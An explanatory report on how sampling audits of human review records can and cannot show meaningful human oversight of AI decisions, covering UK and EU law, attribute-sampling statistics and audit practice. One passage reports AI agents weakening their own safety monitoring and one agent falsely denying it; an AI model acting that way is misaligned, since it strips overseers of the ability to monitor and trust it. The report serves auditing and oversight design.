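# What sampling audits of human review records can and cannot prove about AI oversight

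## What review records are and what they are asked to prove

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people often have an employee approve or override the system's recommendations, such as to pay a claim, refuse a loan or shortlist an applicant. The software logs the employee's action in a review record, which shows who acted, when, whether they approved or overrode the recommendation, and any reason they gave. When customers, regulators or auditors ask whether people really oversee an AI system, organisations often give them these records as evidence. There may be tens of thousands of records a month, so an auditor normally examines a random sample.

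Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for the body that represents London's local councils, describes four roles people can have in dealing with AI systems: an officer who gives a model feedback during its training, a board that chooses which tools to buy, a resident who complains that an output is wrong, and an officer who reviews outputs and corrects their errors while delivering a service. A review log records the reviewing officer's approvals and overrides. For automated decision-making (ADM), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, which a person can ask for after a machine has decided (*What are the ADM safeguards?*). A log of routine approvals is therefore evidence about involvement.

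### A claims office with 40 reviewers

In an invented claims office, an AI system recommends an outcome on 40,000 claims each month. Forty reviewers take 1,000 claims each and either approve or override each recommendation. Over 21 working days of seven and a half hours, a reviewer has to close about 48 claims a day, which leaves a little over nine minutes per claim if they do nothing else. One line in the log might hold a claim number, the recommendation "refuse", the reviewer's staff number, the action "approve", a date and time, and an empty box for reasons. At the end of the month, the office has 40,000 such lines and can truthfully say that a named employee signed off every decision.

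The office has good reasons to want to say so, and one is public unease about automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults were concerned that computers would increasingly take important decisions about them without human involvement.

The legal reason probably weighs more. The UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now contains an Article 22A, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Leiu (2026), in the law-firm briefing *Automated decision-making*, dates the change to 5 February 2026. When a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations,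 obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If the decision also rests on special category data, such as health information, the organisation may not fully automate it unless it meets one of a few narrow conditions, such as having the person's explicit consent. A claims office that can show meaningful human involvement on every claim avoids these particular duties.

Before the change, the law restricted solely automated decisions much more broadly. Shoosmiths pointed out that this gave organisations an incentive to add a human step so that the rule would not apply. Much of that incentive has gone for ordinary data, but an office that reads medical reports still has it.

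The ICO cites a government survey of firms that had adopted AI for any purpose, including decisions about people. In the survey, 84% of firms said they check the AI's outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. However, these figures are self-reported, and SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reported that the ICO had separately concluded that many employers with automated recruitment are probably taking solely automated decisions.

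Companies can be fined heavily for leaving humans out of decisions, which gives them a reason to keep complete logs of human approvals. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and had told drivers too little about it. Uber has appealed.

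### Three claims in one log

An organisation that offers its log as proof of oversight is making three claims together:

1. Someone recorded a review of the AI's output.
2. A person examined the case.
3. The examination would have caught an error, had there been one.

Suppose a storm damages a roof on 3 March, two days after the owner's policy began. The AI misreads the start date as 10 March and recommends refusal. One reviewer approves the refusal from the summary screen without opening the file. A second reads the owner's account and the builder's estimate with some care, but takes the start date from the AI's summary and also approves the refusal. A more thorough reviewer would check the date against the policy itself and override the recommendation. The two approvals look the same in the log, although only the second reviewer examined the claim.

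Now suppose the policy did start on 10 March, so the AI is right to recommend refusal. All three reviewers approve the recommendation, and you can no longer tell even the thorough one from the others by reading the log. If the AI is usually right, most of the office's 40,000 records are like this.

The reviewer who read the file but accepted the date without checking it showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A person can read a file attentively and still show this bias by relying on the machine's answer instead of making the one check that mattered.

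A review is substantive if a competent person examines the case and would change the outcome if it were wrong. It is perfunctory if it enters the record although the person did not examine the case closely enough to notice an error. By these definitions, both approvals of the wrong refusal were perfunctory, including the one that followed several minutes of honest reading. The record can also omit a substantive review, as when a reviewer works through a claim thoroughly, settles it correctly and forgets to press the button.

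The claim that reviewers would catch errors is the one that matters to the roof's owner, and it is the hardest to support because it concerns what a reviewer would have done in circumstances that mostly did not arise. No reviewer catches everything, so the claim is useful when stated as a catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers reject or correct. Calculating that rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and a log of approvals and overrides does not contain that information.

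### What the law asks of the reviewer

The legal standards cover much more than whether a record exists. The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026) interprets "meaningful" involvement as active and more than a token gesture. The reviewer should be involved while the outcome can still change, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and consider the data behind the decision. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

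Only the duty to keep a record concerns the log itself, while taking account of the data is part of examining the case. Training and authority make a reviewer more likely to catch an error, but a well-trained reviewer with full authority may still miss most of the AI's mistakes, and the draft does not specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. The test needs both conditions because routine agreement may simply mean that the AI is good. But the organisation then needs other evidence of genuine assessment, because a long record of approvals shows only that the reviewer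 routinely agreed.

Courts have also looked at more than paperwork. Shoosmiths cite an Austrian decision in which record keeping was one of six controls the court gave weight to when it considered whether processing was solely automated. The other five were training advisers to assess cases independently, routine human scrutiny of results, discussing outcomes with the people affected, a right to independent review, and moderation of decisions.

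The ICO's criteria are not yet final. ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until 29 May. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, and the schedule in the ICO's *Technology* gives only "Winter 2026" for publication. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, and Leiu notes that regulations made in 2026 require the ICO to prepare that code. The details could therefore change, but the words "meaningful human involvement" are in the legislation and are already binding.

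The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed to allow human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*).

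Neither set of duties applies yet. An amending law published on 24 July 2026 postponed them (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The date for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The date for AI embedded in products is now 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

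The AI Act also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a statute. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. In the claims office, for example, the supplier can display a warning on the screen, but the office sets each reviewer's quota of 48 claims a day.

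The Dutch data protection authority issued its own guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. The guidance concerns the EU's version of the GDPR, which already applies, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Uber was fined under the EU GDPR.

### Two uses of sampling

"Sampling" can refer to two different practices. In the first, people review only some of the AI's decisions. The claims office, for example, could cut its costs by keeping two reviewers, who together check 2,000 claims a month, and letting the other 38,000 recommendations take effect without review. In the second, reviewers check all 40,000 claims, and an auditor later samples, say, 300 of the review records to find out whether the reviews took place as the office describes.

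Spot-checking and auditing differ in what happens to cases outside the sample. With spot-checking, no person looks at the decisions outside the 2,000. In an audit, the cases outside the 300 also had a reviewer, or should have, and the auditor uses the 300 records to learn about the rest.

The ICO's draft of March 2026 rejected spot-checking as a route to meaningful human involvement. Its criteria apply every time a person takes part in a decision about someone, and ad hoc checks leave some decisions unchecked. A well-drawn sample of 2,000 claims could give the office a good estimate of its AI error rate, the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them, but the other 38,000 claimants would still have had solely automated decisions. Auditors' use of samples therefore does not justify a 5% spot check as a form of human involvement.

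The ICO's objection does not apply to sampling audits. The law requires a person to be involved in each decision, which is different from requiring an auditor to reread each review.

*Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, also asks organisations to document how they will test the AI system for accuracy and bias, including the sampling method and size, the target accuracy rates and the acceptable tolerance. Because this sample tests the AI, it could show how often the claims office's system is wrong, but not whether any of the 40 reviewers would notice its errors.

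Under the toolkit, organisations should log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them, including each override and the reasons for it. They should also give reviewers adequate training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. They may run "mystery shopping" exercises that feed reviewers deliberately misleading information.

The more general log matters because reasons for overrides alone would document only the claims on which a reviewer disagreed with the AI, where there is already some sign that a person was paying attention. Approvals would still be recorded without explanation. Even with both logs in place, an auditor has no figure from the ICO for how many review records to draw or how many missing approvals are too many.

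## What a random sample of records establishes

Financial auditors have long had to decide how many documents to read and how many missing signatures to accept. For yes-or-no questions, they use attribute sampling, in which they check a random sample for one property to bound how often that property is missing in the whole population. An auditor can do the same with the claims office's 40,000 monthly review records.

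### Planning and drawing the sample

The auditor starts by defining the population, for example every claim on which the AI made a recommendation in March. The *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO/CIGIE, 2026) is published by the US Government Accountability Office and the council of federal inspectors general for audits of federal bodies. Auditors who follow it describe where the list of items came from, test whether it is complete and state the period it covers. A sample from March supports a conclusion only about March.

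Next the auditor defines a deviation, a sampled record that lacks the required property. GAO/CIGIE's example for payments is an invoice "not approved and initialed by an authorized individual". In the claims office, a record could count as a deviation if it fails any of these checks:

- It shows an approval or an override.
- The staff number belongs to someone who had authority to review claims on that date.
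- The logged time is earlier than the payment or the refusal letter.

The auditor also has to decide what to do when a check is impossible, say because nobody can find the refusal letter. The main US standard on the subject is *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The standard ordinarily treats an item the auditor cannot test as a deviation. If such items were left out, an office could improve its results by losing its worst files.

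Before drawing a sample, the auditor sets two numbers. The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate at which the auditor will still rely on the control. The accepted sampling risk is, here, the risk that a sample looks good by chance although the true rate is above the tolerable one. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less for an auditor who wants a high degree of assurance from the sample, and 10% or more for one who can also rely on other tests. It mentions a sampling risk of 5% to 10%.

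Statistics cannot determine the tolerable rate. In the claims office, 5% means 2,000 claims a month, and accountants' use of that figure is a poor reason to adopt it there. Accountants can tolerate it because a missing approval does not necessarily make the accounts wrong. As the PCAOB points out, a payment with no evidence of approval may still be proper. But a claimant whose case nobody reviewed has had a solely automated decision, even if the amount was right.

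The records have to be selected at random. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large accounting firms and found that five let their staff select items haphazardly, meaning without a deliberate pattern or a random device. Auditing standards allow this, but the calculations below do not apply to it because each record's chance of selection is unknown. There is little excuse for haphazard selection with a digital log, since a spreadsheet can pick 60 random line numbers in seconds.

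### Why 59 clean records are enough for 5%

Suppose a share p of the records deviate. The probability that n records drawn at random are all clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, ten records will all be clean 60% of the time, so a clean sample of ten is only weak evidence that the deviation rate is below 5%. The probability of a clean sample falls to 21% with 30 records, 5.1% with 58, and 4.8% with 59.

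Fifty-nine is the smallest random sample that, if it contains no deviations, gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of records deviate. If the true rate were 5% or higher, a clean sample of that size would occur less than one time in 20. The number comes from solving 0.95^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, and rounding up.

If a random sample of n records contains no deviations, the upper bound on the deviation rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2023), an industrial quality-control standard, gives this formula. For 60 clean records, the bound is 4.87%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same result and is easier to do in your head.

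The 95% confidence level means that an auditor who used this method many times would set an upper bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The auditor cannot tell from a single clean sample whether its bound is one of the correct ones.

The PCAOB illustrates its standard with a sample of 60 items, no deviations and a tolerable rate of 5%, and concludes that the auditor may regard the sampling risk as acceptably low. The formula agrees, with one record to spare. Other auditors use smaller samples. Christensen and colleagues put the range for the firms they surveyed at 22 to 59 items, and GAO/CIGIE allow 45 when the auditor expects no deviations. These figures all follow from (1 − p)^n with different inputs:

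| Clean records needed | Confidence | Deviation rate ruled out | Claims a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 90% | 10% | 4,000 |
| 45 | 90% | 5% | 2,000 |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | 2,000 |
| 299 | 95% | 1% | 400 |
| 2,995 | 95% | 0.1% | 40 |

GAO/CIGIE justify 90% confidence by saying that auditors also learn about the same controls in other ways, such as watching people work and testing the underlying balances. That justification does not apply if the sample of review records is the only evidence about the claims office.

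All of this assumes that the auditor recognises every deviation in the sample. ASTM's standard includes a correction for inspectors who sometimes pass a bad item. If the auditor wrongly passes one deviation in ten, the upper bound on the deviation rate from 60 apparently clean records rises from 4.9% to 5.4%. The correction works only if someone knows how often the auditor misses a deviation.

### When the sample contains deviations

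When a sample of n records contains k deviations, the auditor finds the value of p at which k or fewer deviations would occur only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this value the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, upper bound. At that p, the binomial probabilities of 0 through k deviations add up to 0.05. When k = 0, the sum has only one term and reduces to the formula above.

Most auditors look the answer up. The textbook publisher McGraw Hill reprints the evaluation tables of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which give these upper bounds at 5% risk:

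| Records sampled | No deviations | 1 deviation | 2 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Suppose one of the 60 records has no staff number. The auditor can no longer conclude that the deviation rate is below 5%. The best single estimate is one in 60, or 1.7%, but the upper bound is 7.7%.

In the PCAOB's example, two or more deviations in a sample of 60 may be too many, but the standard includes no guidance on exactly one. If the true deviation rate is 5%, a sample of 60 contains no deviations 4.6% of the time and at most one 19% of the time. An auditor who accepts one deviation is therefore about four times as likely to clear an office that should fail as an auditor who accepts none.

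An auditor who expects a few deviations can plan for them by drawing a larger sample. At 90% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, GAO and CIGIE accept one deviation in 78 records or two in 105.

Adding records after a disappointing result is more contentious. Two firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues said an auditor may double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations appear, while another said it typically does not expand samples because more deviations are likely to follow. GAO/CIGIE generally advise against expansion unless the auditor planned it in advance. A single planned doubling adds little risk. If the auditor draws 60 more records only after finding exactly one deviation, and then accepts the control only if the second batch is clean, the chance of accepting a control with a true deviation rate of 5% rises from 4.6% to 5.3%. But an auditor who keeps drawing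 batches of 60 until one is clean will eventually get a clean batch from almost any office.

The cause of a deviation matters as well as the count. A single deviation in the sample might come from a reviewer who forgot to press a button once, or from a software fault that dropped the staff number from every record that afternoon. The auditor has to investigate to find out which.

### Small populations

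The binomial formula treats the population as practically unlimited, so drawing one record does not change the odds for the next. With 40,000 records and a sample of 60, the error from this assumption is negligible. GAO/CIGIE's tables assume a population of more than 5,000 items. For smaller populations, GAO/CIGIE describes the effect as generally small unless the sample exceeds 10% of the population.

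Above that share, the auditor should use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a finite set. Suppose the office handles 100 claims a month that involve a death, and the auditor wants 95% confidence that fewer than five of those records deviate. The auditor then needs 45 clean records instead of 59, which is only 14 fewer and still nearly half the files. The information a sample provides depends mostly on its absolute size, not on the percentage of the population it covers, as people often expect. A sample of 60 records provides about as much information about 40,000 claims as about 4 million.

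### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose that for one claim in 1,000, the software sends a refusal letter before anyone has reviewed the claim. Forty people a month receive such a letter. The chance that a random sample of 60 records includes at least one of these claims is 1 − 0.999^60, or 5.8%. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 2,995 records, about 50 times as many.

The auditor should therefore expect a clean sample of 60 whether or not the fault exists. Whether that matters depends on the harm the fault would cause. An office might reasonably tolerate 40 missing staff numbers, but 40 unreviewed refusals of urgent medical claims would be serious.

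Some faults don't require sampling. A short database query can find every missing staff number in the log's 40,000 lines. If the payment system supplies its dates in a usable form, a query can compare those too. Sampling is useful where a person has to open something, such as a scanned letter or a paper list of authorised staff.

When no query can find the faults, an auditor can check the records likely to contain them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors question AI researchers about work they did with AI, to check that the researchers understand it. They calculate that if 5% of projects would fail, 45 randomly chosen audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 have a 99% chance. At low failure rates, they recommend using signs of risk to choose what to audit. However, GAO/CIGIE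 warn that auditors may not project results from hand-picked items onto the rest, so an auditor who wants both to find rare faults and to bound the overall rate needs a targeted selection and a separate random one.

### Groups hidden in the total

The deviation rate for the whole office is an average, so it can conceal a reviewer whose work is worthless. Suppose one of the 40 reviewers approves every claim without reading it. That person's 1,000 claims make up 2.5% of the total, so a random sample of 60 misses them altogether 22% of the time. On average, the sample contains 1.5 of that reviewer's records, and those will look like ordinary approvals.

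Even if the auditor could identify every one of those records as a failure, they would amount to a failure rate of only 2.5%, half of the 5% the auditor has agreed to tolerate. If two reviewers failed on every claim they handled, the office would only just reach the limit.

The remedy is to stratify, which means dividing the population into groups and sampling each one. Under GAO/CIGIE's guidance on audits of several sites, which transfers well to reviewers, separate samples make sense when people apply a control differently from place to place or when the auditor needs a separate conclusion about each. The sample size depends on what the auditor wants to know. Two records from each reviewer, 80 in all, ensure that everyone is included but provide almost no information about any individual. To bound each reviewer's rate at 5%, the auditor needs 59 clean records per person, or 2,360 in total.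 Spreading the work over a year means checking only five records per reviewer per month, but the auditor would learn about a bad reviewer late.

An auditor can divide the log by time of shift or type of decision as well as by reviewer, because people may skip steps in the last hour of a shift or treat refusals differently from payments. If the office refuses one claim in ten, a sample of 60 contains about six refusals. Even if all six are clean, the upper bound on the deviation rate among refusals is 39%. An auditor who cares most about people wrongly denied money should draw a full sample from the refusals.

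An auditor who samples some groups at a higher rate than others must weight the results. Suppose refusals are a tenth of all claims, and the auditor draws 60 refused claims and 60 paid ones and finds one deviation, among the refusals. Pooling the two samples gives a deviation rate of one in 120, or 0.8%. The correct estimate for the whole office is a tenth of the 1.7% rate among refusals, or about 0.2%.

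Clustering leaves the auditor with fewer independent observations than the record count suggests. To save time, an auditor might pick six reviewer-days at random and read ten records from each. Records from one person on one day tend to resemble each other, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which for clusters of equal size is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per cluster and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between records in the same cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 60 records are then equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and a clean result puts an upper bound of roughly 13% on the rate. If all the records from each reviewer-day had the same outcome, the 60 would be equivalent to six.

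This correction applies when the auditor selects records in clusters. A simple random sample from the full log doesn't need it for the office-wide rate, even if the failures bunch together.

### Decisions that never reached the log

Suppose the AI also settled 2,000 small claims overnight in March, with no reviewer and no entry in the review log. The office made 42,000 decisions but has only 40,000 records. An auditor could read all 40,000 records and find nothing wrong.

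The PCAOB likewise says of accounts that sampling the recorded items cannot reveal the omitted ones. The auditor has to start from a source that should contain everything. In GAO/CIGIE's example, the auditor picks deliveries from a company's shipping log and traces each one to the recorded sales. In the claims office, the equivalent sources are the bank's payment file and the archive of refusal letters. A random sample of 60 decisions from those sources would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the overnight settlements, for which the auditor would find no review record. Comparing the totals, 42,000 against 40,000, would expose the gap sooner.

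The same limit applies when researchers sample records about AI systems. *RSI-Prime* (2026), a paper on training models to train other models, describes a check in which two annotators examined each of 400 randomly sampled decision records. The paper notes that the check could not estimate how many decisions the annotation had missed, because it sampled existing records.

Protecting a log from later edits does not make it complete or accurate. Many systems use a hash chain, in which each entry carries a short fingerprint computed from the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a hash-chained logging system for AI agents and explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The system protects the events that reach the recorder, but some may never reach it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions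 and fabrications. A hash-chained log kept by the software that ran the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Detecting such omissions and fabrications seems to depend more on who writes the log than on how well it is protected from edits.

Monitoring can also lapse because the AI system being monitored weakens it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI reported in October, in which AI agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The incidents involved software work rather than logs of human review, but they are a good reason to take the comparison list from a system that the AI cannot alter.

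### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the auditor checks that the payment file and the letter archive together cover all of March's decisions, then draws 60 decisions from them at random. If each of the 60 has a matching review record with an authorised reviewer's number, and each review came before the payment or letter, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of March's decisions lacked such a record.

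That finding rules out some serious failures. If the office had suspended review for one week of the month, about 24% of decisions would lack a proper record, and the chance of a clean sample would be less than one in a million. The chance would be similarly small if a manager had logged a quarter of the approvals in bulk after the letters had gone out.

The timing check is also legally relevant, because under the ICO's draft guidance the reviewer should be involved while the outcome can still change. A review logged after the refusal letter would probably not meet that test, however careful it was. The check on authority is somewhat weaker, because a staff number identifies only an account, and colleagues sometimes share passwords.

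A clean sample therefore supports the conclusion that, in all but a small share of cases, authorised people recorded reviews before the decisions took effect. They may have done so without examining the claims, which is a nonsampling risk that a larger sample does not reduce. For example, both approvals of the wrongly refused roof claim would pass every check.

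## Why a clean sample can coexist with empty review

An auditor who read all 40,000 of March's records instead of 60 would eliminate sampling risk but still face nonsampling risk, the risk of a wrong conclusion for any reason other than an unrepresentative sample. The PCAOB's sampling standard describes two sources of this risk. An auditor may choose a procedure that does not suit the objective, or may examine a document and fail to recognise an error in it.

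The standard's example of an unsuitable procedure is asking customers to confirm the debts a company has recorded. However many customers reply, the auditor learns nothing about debts the company left out. An auditor makes a similar mistake by checking a log for approvals to find out whether people examined the claims. An auditor can also fail to recognise an error. For example, an auditor who reopened the roof claim and took the policy's start date from the AI's summary would miss the same error the reviewer missed.

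Better statistics would not show whether an approval means that someone read the file. The PCAOB notes that the choice between statistical and nonstatistical sampling does not directly affect whether the evidence about each item is appropriate. The "95%" in the auditor's conclusion describes only how well the 60 sampled records represent all 40,000. Under the PCAOB's standard, sampling is also generally unsuitable for controls that leave no documentary evidence of performance. A reviewer who presses "approve" leaves a record of doing so, but may leave no record of having read the builder's estimate.

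The PCAOB expects good planning, supervision and quality control to make nonsampling risk negligible, and an appendix to the standard assumes that they have. (An amended version of the paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026.) That is reasonable when a supervisor can point out a better procedure, such as tracing shipments to find unrecorded sales. But supervision cannot help an auditor learn from a list of approvals what the reviewers read.

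### What company auditors learned about sign-offs

Company auditors have dealt with this problem for more than 20 years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made auditors of larger US public companies report on internal controls over the accounts, and many of those controls consist of someone looking at a document and signing it.

The first US standard for these audits, printed in the Federal Register (2004), used the example of a voucher package, the bundle of papers behind a payment. A signature on the package does not necessarily mean that the signer reviewed it carefully, since they may have glanced at it or not looked at all. If the signature was not persuasive enough, the auditor had to redo the work by checking the prices and arithmetic. The auditor could also ask the signer what they look for and how many errors they have found, and ask supervisors about errors the signer missed.

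Those questions would suit the claims office. If a reviewer handles 12,000 claims a year and cannot describe a single error they caught, either the AI is remarkably good or the reviewer is not checking its work. Under the 2004 standard, though, answers alone were not sufficient evidence. Neither was a good history, because an employee who performed a control well last year may since have become complacent or distracted.

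A later standard replaced that one, but auditors kept relying on signatures. In October 2013 the regulator's staff issued an alert about problems that inspectors often cited in audits of internal control. The Center for Audit Quality, a policy body for the profession, summarised the alert in a reminder to accounting firms, *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*. According to that summary, checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" about whether the control is effective.

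The warning concerned management review controls, in which managers look over totals or estimates, such as actual spending against the budget, to catch misstatements. The summary lists what auditors should examine instead of the signature. Its main items have close equivalents in the claims office:

- **The reviewer's expectations.** A manager needs a fairly predictable figure in mind before a wrong one will stand out. A claims reviewer needs some idea of the right outcome that does not come from the AI.
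- **Criteria for investigation.** The auditor asks how large a difference has to be before the manager looks into it. For claims, a criterion might be any mismatch between the AI's summary and the policy.
- **Steps taken.** The auditor looks for evidence of how the reviewer identified, investigated and resolved differences, and what they concluded.
- **Competence and authority.** The reviewer has to understand policy terms and be free to override the AI.

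The Center for Audit Quality adds that when a review depends on a system-generated report, the auditor has to test the controls over the report as well as the review. The reviewer who read the roof file but trusted the date in the AI's summary shows why. An auditor also must not conclude that a control works because other tests found no errors. If the claims office's AI is right 98% of the time, 98% of decisions will be right even if all 40 reviewers approve everything without reading it.

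Auditors' own work goes through a similar review. Before a firm issues an audit report, an engagement quality reviewer evaluates the team's main judgements. The regulator reported in December 2013 that firms' written methods for this review generally met its standard, but that firms did not always carry out the review properly. In a number of audits where inspectors found deficiencies, the quality reviewer should have found them first.

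The problem persisted after the 2013 warning. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) still lists, among the deficiencies inspectors frequently see, audit teams that never evaluated the specific steps a manager took to review assumptions, such as those about revenue growth. These teams had a detailed standard to follow and a regulator inspecting their files. Auditors of AI oversight often have neither, so they will probably be at least as tempted to check only for a sign-off.

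### Whether more paperwork helps

An obvious response is to make reviewers write down more. In *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020) studied how that had worked in company accounts. They held 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight with the companies' audit teams. They conclude that initials on a document show that a reviewer saw it but provide no evidence of how good the review was.

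The people Fogarty and colleagues interviewed thought that adding more documentation brought diminishing returns. Detailed notes about a judgement prompted more questions, which called for more notes. Auditors rarely dropped a requirement from one year to the next, and their files could even name the school a reviewer had attended. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that auditors can get far better evidence by attending the meeting where managers carry out the review than by collecting calendar invitations and slides. Some companies already invited their auditors to watch.

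The companies in the study were volunteers, and people who have to produce paperwork have a reason to call it excessive. The researchers also did not measure whether better-documented reviews caught more errors. The study is therefore better evidence for its narrow point about initials, which the regulator's staff had also made, than for its broader complaint about documentation. Observation also has weaknesses. Managers can settle matters at a private meeting beforehand, a risk noted in the study. According to the 2004 standard in the Federal Register, an observation is also evidence only about the moment when the auditor made it.

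Accountants have begun to apply this experience to AI. COSO, a committee of US accounting and auditing bodies, publishes a widely known framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) contrasts two managers who use AI to match accounting entries to supporting documents. One approves the entries using only the AI's output. The other redoes the matching, for all the items or a sample, and documents the work. COSO says only the first manager is relying on the AI, and it expects stronger evidence in that case, including a record of the prompt and the model version.

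A log could show "approved" for both managers. The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish them either, since COSO uses it for everything from redoing all of the AI's work to sampling exceptions. If the claims office uses the phrase, an auditor should ask what a reviewer does before pressing the button, especially whether they open the policy.

The comparison with company accounts has limits. An auditor can sit in on a management review that may take place once a quarter, but nobody can watch 40,000 claim reviews a month. Redoing a review should still be easier in the claims office than in much of corporate accounting, because the start date of a roof policy has a right answer, while many of the estimates that managers review are matters of judgement.

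### How many empty reviews a clean sample allows

Suppose the auditor runs some check on every sampled record, such as whether the approval came before the letter. Let π be the share of reviews that are perfunctory, s the chance that the check flags a perfunctory review, and f the chance that it flags a substantive one. The share of all records that the check flags, q, is

q = πs + (1 − π)f

If half of the office's 40,000 reviews are perfunctory, and the check flags one in ten of those and none of the others, it flags 2,000 records, or 5%. The auditor observes the 5% and wants to get back to the half. Rearranging the equation gives

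π = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct surveys for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study, which compared the rapid test with a more reliable one, found that the rapid test detected 94% of infections and wrongly gave a positive result for about 3% of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated share of participants with HIV from 5.3% to 2.4%.

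The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV. Surveying more women would have helped much less than validating the test on more people. Auditors of review records usually have no validation study.

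The flag rate alone doesn't tell an auditor how many reviews are perfunctory, because it also depends on how often the check catches perfunctory reviews and how often it wrongly flags substantive ones. A flag rate of 5% could result if half the reviews are perfunctory and the check flags a tenth of them, if 5% are perfunctory and the check flags them all, or if every review is substantive and the check wrongly flags one in 20.

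When s equals f, the formula divides by zero. Suppose a software fault deletes the staff number from 1% of records, whether or not the reviewer read the claim. An auditor who checks for staff numbers will then flag 1% of records whether every reviewer is careful or none is. No sample size can distinguish the two cases, because even reading the entire log would produce about 400 flags in both.

f can even exceed s. Careful reviewers take longer, so more of their approvals may arrive after an automatic deadline. If the check flags 3% of substantive reviews as late and only 1% of perfunctory ones, the flag rate falls from 3% to 1% when an office goes from entirely substantive to entirely perfunctory review. Edwards and colleagues point out that the formula still works if the analyst knows both rates, but an auditor who doesn't know them would take the lower flag rate as a sign that review had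 improved.

Now suppose the check never flags a substantive review, so f is zero and π is q/s. This assumption is cautious because any flags from substantive reviews would leave fewer attributable to perfunctory ones. Sixty clean records put an upper bound of 4.9% on q. If the check flags one perfunctory review in ten, the upper bound on π is ten times as high, at 49%. The auditor can therefore find no flags in the sample even when nearly 19,500 of the month's 40,000 reviews are perfunctory.

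Five hundred clean records bring the bound on q down to 0.6% and the bound on π down to 6%, or about 2,400 reviews. That is a real improvement, but only if s really is 10%. Where analysts have no validation data, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values, and doing so here shows how much depends on s:

| Share of perfunctory reviews the check flags (s) | Upper bound on perfunctory reviews, 60 clean records | Upper bound, 500 clean records |
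|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 49% | 6% |
| 5% | 97% | 12% |
| 1% | none | 60% |
| 0% | none | none |

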